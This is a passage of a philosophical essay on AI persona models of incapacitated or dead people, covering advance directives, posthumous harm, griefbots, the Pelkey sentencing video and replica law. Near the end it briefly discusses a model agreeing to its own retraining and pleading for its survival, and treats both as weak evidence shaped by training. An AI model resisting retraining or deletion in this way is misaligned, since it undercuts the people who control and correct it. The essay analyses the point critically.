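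If the patient is a different person from the letter writer, the model would impose a dead woman's values on someone who never held them. Making the model more accurate wouldn't help, because it would still represent the wrong person. But the same premise would also mean that the patient has no claim on Ines's savings to pay for her care, and that the daughter at the bedside is visiting a stranger. Few people would accept that. An animalist needn't accept it, because animalism holds that a person is a human animal, and the same animal wrote the letter and now has pneumonia.

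Even if the patient is still Ines, that doesn't give her old values control, just as her opinions at 30 didn't bind her at 70. Someone who follows Parfit can skip the question of identity and point out that the patient has few direct psychological links to the person who wrote the letter. As with the Russian nobleman, this doesn't show whose values are better. Unlike the nobleman, Ines can't argue with her younger self's plan, but she can still enjoy the radio, and she is the one who would die.

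Even on Dworkin's view, the model's prediction doesn't have the force of Margo's document, because Margo's document recorded a decision. Ines left no decision for her daughter to obey. She wrote a sentence in a letter, and the model extended it to a case she may never have considered. Dworkin could still say that Ines has a critical interest in not living on in this condition, and treat the letter and the prediction as evidence of it. On Dresser's view, they would count for much less than how Ines spends her days.

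The model's answer also depends on which years of Ines's life it learned from. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes predicting what a patient now prefers about a future illness from predicting what the future person will prefer. A model trained only on the letters Ines wrote before her diagnosis can at best do the first. If the developer added recordings from the care home, where she enjoys the radio, its answer might shift towards antibiotics. The developer's choice of cut-off date for the training data would then partly settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, and Ines's daughter might never know that choice had been made.

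This difficulty is much smaller for a patient who is unconscious after a car accident and likely to wake next week. She will probably have much the same values when she wakes, and until then there is no contented later self whose interests could conflict with them. A model of her recent opinions could be useful evidence about whether she would want a risky operation.

Ines could have dealt with her own case while she was well by writing down whether her later contentment should count. If she had written that doctors should treat her for as long as she seemed to be enjoying herself, her daughter could have followed that instruction by watching whether Ines seemed to enjoy the radio.

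## Speaking and consenting for the dead

After Ines dies, no one can give her another happy afternoon with the radio. If her daughter still ought to respect her wishes about her letters and her model, the reason can't be how Ines will feel.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist it hasn't come, and once it has come we no longer exist. His argument seems to cover events after death too. Publishing Ines's letters after she dies can't embarrass her or spoil her life, because she no longer exists.

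Joel Feinberg disagreed. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he holds that harming someone means setting back her interests, the things in which she has a stake, whether or not she notices. He imagines a woman who spends thirty years building an institution. It collapses a month before she dies, but her friends hide this from her and she dies contented. Many people would still say that things went badly for her. Feinberg then moves the collapse to after her death. She feels the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why the date should determine whether she was harmed.

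George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim of such a harm is the person as she was when alive, and Feinberg adopted this view. Pitcher denied that this requires later events to cause earlier ones. If the world ends during the next president's term, the current president is already the second-to-last, though nobody knows it yet. In the same way, if Ines asks her son to burn her letters and he trains a model on them after her death, he makes it true that she was trusting someone who would let her down.

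David Boonin argues in *Dead Wrong* (2019) that events after a person's death can harm that person. He starts with a wife whose husband deceives her, and who is worse off even if she never finds out. He thinks the best explanation is that the deception frustrates one of her desires, whether or not she ever feels frustrated. People also have desires about what happens after they die, and he sees no good reason to treat those desires differently.

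A follower of Epicurus can reject the example of the wife by saying that her husband wronged her without harming her. Someone who accepts the example can still point out that the wife is alive, so there is somebody whose marriage is worse than she thinks. On Pitcher's account, Ines was already badly off in years when nothing had yet gone wrong, which is hard to believe. Many desires also seem to have little bearing on how well a person's life goes. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger on a train, hoping that she recovers, and never hearing of her again. If she does recover, his own life hardly goes better as a result. A defender of posthumous harm therefore has to count only desires closely connected with a person's own life, such as Ines's wishes about her letters.

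The philosopher Joan Callahan explained our respect for the wishes of the dead without supposing that anyone can harm them. Honouring a will benefits the heirs and reassures people who are making their own. This would explain most of what we do, but it gives Ines's son little reason to burn the letters if nobody else knows he promised to. Many people would think he ought to burn them anyway, and Feinberg and Pitcher can explain why.

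*Governing Ghostbots*, quoted in Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025), raises the possibility that a chatbot of a dead person harms the "antemortem persona", which is close to Pitcher's view. If so, Ines's interests limit what other people may do with her letters, but they don't give any person or program the power to speak for her. Similarly, a stranger who correctly predicts a baby's interests still can't sign contracts for the baby.

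### What stops at death and what goes on

An agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies, even if it comes from a power of attorney that Ines wrote to survive her losing capacity. Once dead, Ines can no longer correct or dismiss her agent. Her property also passes to her estate, so an agent who kept selling it would be selling something that other people now have a claim to.

Under the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement, a human agent's authority lasts until the agent learns of the principal's death. With software, someone needs to report the death. If Ines dies on a Friday and nobody disconnects her model, it may accept an invitation in her name on Monday. Requiring annual renewal would help, but the model could still write letters for eleven months after her death. A shorter limit, or asking a named relative to confirm that she is alive, would work better.

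Ines can still make many decisions while she is alive that take effect after her death. Her will distributes her property, and her executor has the authority to carry it out. But the executor has to follow what she wrote and can't redistribute the estate on the grounds that she would have changed her mind by now. She can also register as an organ donor, and under the uniform act that most US states have adopted, her relatives generally can't revoke the gift once she has died.

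A trust leaves more room for new decisions. Ines could leave money to a trustee and instruct him to give it to whichever bookkeeping students seem most deserving, and he might still be choosing among them decades later. These would be his decisions, made with power she gave him, and a court could remove him if he abused it. She could also tell him to consult her model. Her values could then influence decisions about people born after her death, without anyone pretending she had made them.

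Publicity rights, which cover the commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness, can also survive death. Heirs or a trust usually hold them. The actor Robin Williams used a trust to restrict commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. The holder can license a dead singer's face to a film studio, but that doesn't mean the singer endorsed the film.

### Finishing the novel

A model of a dead person could carry out instructions she recorded, report what she would probably have thought, or make a decision she never made. Iglesias and colleagues' hypothetical novelist with Alzheimer's disease is the strongest example in favor of letting a model carry out instructions.

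Suppose the novelist's spouse follows the note she left, runs the model on her outline and gets an ending she would have endorsed. Iglesias and colleagues say she has "finished" the book through the model. The training material embodies her skill and imagination, the outline records her plans, and both played a large part in producing the text. They call this a second-best way to finish a novel, since she would have preferred to write it herself.

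This seems a reasonable description because she had already made the important decisions. She wanted the book finished, settled the ending, and chose the tool and the person who would run it. Asking whether she would have endorsed the result is then a way to check the work against those decisions.

Some decisions still remain. If her spouse runs the model forty times, he gets forty endings that all follow the outline. In one, the heroine leaves her brother without a word, and in another she forgives him at the station. Whichever ending he sends to the publisher, his choice affects the book. The author could have addressed this in her note by telling him to use the first complete draft or by saying she trusted him to choose.

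Suppose the book sells well and the publisher asks for a sequel. The model can write one in her style, and it may predict that she would have been delighted to write it. But she left no outline and never decided that there should be a second book. In the first case, asking what she would have endorsed was a way to check whether the model had carried out her decision. For the sequel, she made no such decision, and a claim about what she would have agreed to can't replace one. If the heirs hold the copyright, they can commission the sequel themselves, but they should publish it as a sequel they commissioned.

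The difference doesn't depend on how much text the model writes. If she had left instructions for a sequel, the model could write all of it and still be carrying out her plan. If a film company asked to change one line so that the heroine lives, the model would have to write only a few words, but by accepting the change it would make a new decision about her book.

The model might still help the heirs consider the film company's offer. It could predict that she probably would have hated a happy ending, and they could use it to find three letters in which she complained about one. They could then weigh this against the money. As with a patient's family, the model provides evidence to the people who have the authority to decide.

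### Deleting the model of Dennett

According to Karpus and Strasser, the makers of DigiDan agreed with Daniel Dennett that they would give no third party access to the model and would not keep it after his death. They kept to both terms.

The instruction was easy to follow because the researchers knew what to remove and when. They didn't have to predict anything or decide whether DigiDan was a continuation of Dennett, a counterfeit of him, or neither.

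Suppose they had hesitated and asked DigiDan whether it would like to stay online for the sake of philosophy students. DigiDan couldn't have released them from the agreement, even if it had given a thoughtful argument for staying, in a style that experts often mistook for Dennett's. Dennett might have been persuaded by the same argument while he was alive, but he had already decided what should happen when he died.

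Deletion can also lose something valuable, since future scholars might have learned from the model. That is a reason to discuss the terms carefully with the source person, but it doesn't justify ignoring them afterwards, because people who expect that may refuse to take part.

### A dead man's forgiveness

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The judge then watched a video of an AI recreation of Pelkey, which disclosed that it was AI, told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends, and talked about forgiveness.

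Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, confirmed to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she wrote the speech herself and meant it to sway the judge. AI supplied only Pelkey's likeness and voice. The case therefore shows what can happen when a court hears one person's belief about a dead man in an AI version of his voice, but it doesn't test how well a persona model can predict someone.

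Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes him as finding it "genuine" and referring to Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness". Lang also said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Pelkey himself had made no request, and his family, speaking for themselves, had asked for the maximum, as CBS News reported at the time. Lang was treating even the figure's silence about the maximum as evidence about Pelkey. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available.

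On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the video wasn't reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. Prosecutors had argued it was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. It also matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read out in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) adds that the state and the family thought the video was clearly credited as Wales's work.

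In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the judges objected that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. They thought no disclaimer could have fixed this, particularly since the figure in the video had called it a true representation of Pelkey. They did not object to the video's real footage of him.

The judges admitted that the record didn't show precisely how the video had affected the sentence. The video pleaded for forgiveness, yet Horcasitas received the longest possible term, so perhaps it didn't lengthen his sentence. But the judges had no doubt that it had played some part, and they concluded that the procedure had been fundamentally unfair to him. The same judge will resentence him. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read her script aloud herself and that "Chris's sentiment does not change."

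The delivery method matters more than that suggests. When Pelkey's brother read out the written statement, the court heard Pelkey's own words. If Wales says she believes her brother would forgive Horcasitas, the court hears her opinion and can ask how she knows. But forgiving, like consenting, is something a person does. If Pelkey never forgave the man who shot him, a figure with his face can't do it for him, however forgiving he was. A persona model trained on ten years of his messages might have predicted his attitude better than his sister could, but the court's complaint would still apply if the prediction were presented as Pelkey addressing his killer.

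Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, had already objected to the video for a different reason. They argued that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no data from his life could include that experience. This is a fair warning against relying on his earlier opinions. But it also suggests that nobody could build a faithful model for this purpose. It isn't clear which Pelkey the model should match, since he never had to consider forgiving his own killer while he was alive and has no opinions now that he is dead.

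### A chatbot called Jennifer

Jennifer Crecente was murdered in 2006, when she was 18. In 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, found a chatbot with her name and yearbook photograph on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. A user had made it without permission. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) reports that Character.AI acknowledged after a public outcry that the chatbot broke its policies.

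Someone can make such a chatbot from just a name and a photograph, because the base model can supply everything it says. The chatbot would still have been unacceptable if it had been trained on Jennifer's real messages. It would have been a closer likeness, and her father would have had more reason to object. Callahan could say that the wrong was done to her father. Feinberg could add that Jennifer had an interest in what people did with her name, and that this interest survived her death.

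A case is harder to judge when the family makes the model. Joaquin Oliver died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018. His parents had an AI version of him made, at first so that they could hear his voice again, according to Spitale and Germani. They later used it to campaign for gun control, and in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it. Index on Censorship points out that the technology didn't exist when Joaquin died, so he couldn't have consented to this or forbidden it.

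His parents have a much better claim to remember him in this way than a stranger does. They may campaign in his name, publish his photographs and say what they believe he would have wanted. But when the model answers a new question about gun laws, viewers hear a dead boy supporting a policy, and his parents' grief isn't evidence that he did. If he said something relevant while alive, a recording of it would be better evidence and probably just as moving.

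### Asking the model itself

Suppose that after Ines dies, the company that runs her model wants to retrain it on customer-service conversations and sell it to a chain of stationery shops. An employee asks the model whether it agrees, and it replies that it would be delighted.

If the model is answering on Ines's behalf, its authority has ended, and its permission to write to her old colleagues never covered a sale. Ines could have authorised the sale in advance by signing a contract that allowed it. If she did, the company should rely on that contract rather than on the model's expressed delight.

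If the model is answering for itself, the company has too much control over the answer. It chose the training data and the prompt, and could keep changing both until the model agreed. Agreement to retraining is especially weak, since the last round of training may have produced it. Another copy might refuse, and so might the same copy if the employee asked again. A person's employer can put pressure on her too, but usually can't rewrite her preferences before asking for her consent.

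A model might be a new individual who resembles Ines but has interests of its own. People would then have to consider how retraining or deletion affected it, and its answers might be relevant evidence about the model rather than about Ines. A conscious imitation of Ines could have a claim to decent treatment and still have no right to keep using her name, just as an identical twin has no right to sell her sister's letters.

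A model's refusal deserves more attention than its agreement. If a model trained only on Ines's letters objects to selling stationery, the objection may reflect something she cared about, and her daughter should check the letters. Pausing a sale for a fortnight does little harm. But a model's plea for its own survival is weaker evidence about Ines, because it may be a side effect of the training.

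### Conditions for a griefbot

Most proposals for regulating griefbots, which let bereaved people talk to an imitation of the person who died, begin with consent during life. Spitale and Germani want the person to make an informed decision about the model's form and scope, much as she would in a will. The model should use only data she provided or agreed to, and users should always know that they are talking to a simulation. Spitale and Germani would allow it for remembrance or support in grief, but not for selling things, political persuasion or standing in for someone in legal matters. These limits would rule out the videos of both Pelkey and Oliver.

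They distinguish this from the weaker standard that Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska propose, which would accept the next of kin's permission if the dead person left none. The stricter rule would rule out griefbots of almost everyone who has already died, which would be a loss for a widow who wants to hear her husband's stories again. For a private memorial, the family's permission may be enough if nothing suggests he would have objected. It shouldn't be enough for a model that speaks publicly on his behalf, because his family can't give it authority they don't have.

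The bereaved have to consent as well. In an interview for Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*, Nowaczyk-Basińska describes an imaginary father who secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a model of himself. After the funeral, his adult children start getting notifications inviting them to talk to him. He may have meant it kindly, but his consent covers only what the company may do with his data and can't oblige his children to grieve in the way he chose.

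**Stewardship.** Someone has to look after the model once its source person can't. Spitale and Germani would give this role to that person's heirs or estate, who could revise, pause or permanently retire the model. They would treat the company as a custodian with duties to that person and to the users. This is better than leaving the company in charge, since it might use the model to advertise. In another of Nowaczyk-Basińska's examples, a woman asks a model of her grandmother for a carbonara recipe, and it recommends ordering from a delivery service.

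But heirs have interests of their own. If Ines's son can revise the model, he can also make it generate a message telling his sister that their mother always wanted him to have the house. A steward should be able to restrict or end the uses Ines allowed, but not add to them. It would also be sensible to choose a steward who gains nothing from the model's output, and to keep an unaltered copy of the letters.

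Spitale and Germani add that the model should preserve the person and not "reinvent" her. It shouldn't simulate new memories or develop beyond the limits she set. This rule would keep the family's conversations from slowly replacing the letters as the source of her opinions. Taken strictly, it would rule out more than they may intend, because a language model produces new sentences whenever it answers. A workable version would let the model rephrase what Ines recorded, require it to mark anything it inferred, and stop it from claiming to have done anything since she died.

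**Retirement.** Dennett's agreement tied the end of the model to his death, which a griefbot can't do. Ines could instead choose a date, such as five years after her death, or let her daughter end it sooner. Danaher and Nyholm, whom Karpus and Strasser cite, suggest that the dead and their representatives might have less say over time, as with copyright. That may be a good reason to let a historian study Ines's letters in 2120, but it is a less convincing reason to let a company revive a model she had ordered it to delete.

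van Kempen and colleagues propose that companies should verifiably delete a person's data, and remove its influence from their models, after death or a period of inactivity. Deleting a file of adjustments made for one person is simple. Removing her influence from a large model trained on many people's data is much harder, and inactivity is a risky trigger, because someone who hasn't logged in for a year may be in hospital. In a preliminary test, van Kempen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person, while the companion app Replika agreed to. The answer to whether someone gets a griefbot may currently depend on which app their relatives open.

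### The law on replicas of the dead

Laws on replicas mostly determine who may object to one. They don't make its statements the dead person's own.

In the **United States**, rights over a dead person's name, voice and likeness come mainly from state law. California's last for 70 years after death and New York's for 40. Since January 2025, California has also required the rights holders' consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries. But California protects only people whose identities had commercial value when they died or because they died, which includes film stars but probably not a retired bookkeeper. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices as well as faces, and can make suppliers liable for software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas.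 The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would create a national right lasting up to 70 years after death.

These laws mainly cover how people look and sound. A text-only model of Ines that reproduces her opinions and turns of phrase, without her voice or photograph, may fall outside the rules on digital replicas. Her emails have some separate protection. In most states, a company can give an executor the contents of a dead user's messages only if the user consented or a court orders it.

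The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to the dead, as Spitale and Germani note, though member states can make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their data after death. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, including a griefbot, unless it is obvious. The Act also has labelling rules for deepfakes, which it defines as content resembling "existing persons". Van Kempen and colleagues take this to exclude imitations of the dead. A court might read the phrase more broadly, since a fake video of someone who died last week can mislead people as easily as one of a living person.

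Denmark's government proposed a broader right in 2025. Its amendment to the Copyright Act would stop people from publishing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Ines wouldn't have to be famous to benefit. Danish data protection law already covers information about people for ten years after they die, which the EU doesn't require.

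**China** gives the family a more direct role. Under its Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue anyone who violates the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy, and other close relatives can do so if none of them is alive. When fans made an AI avatar of the singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that they hadn't consented and that it "exposed scars", as Spitale and Germani recount. China's rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, also require labels on realistic simulations and the consent of anyone whose face or voice a user edits, which a dead person can't give. Close relatives can ask to see, copy, correct or delete a dead person's data for legitimate purposes of their own, unless the person made other arrangements while alive.
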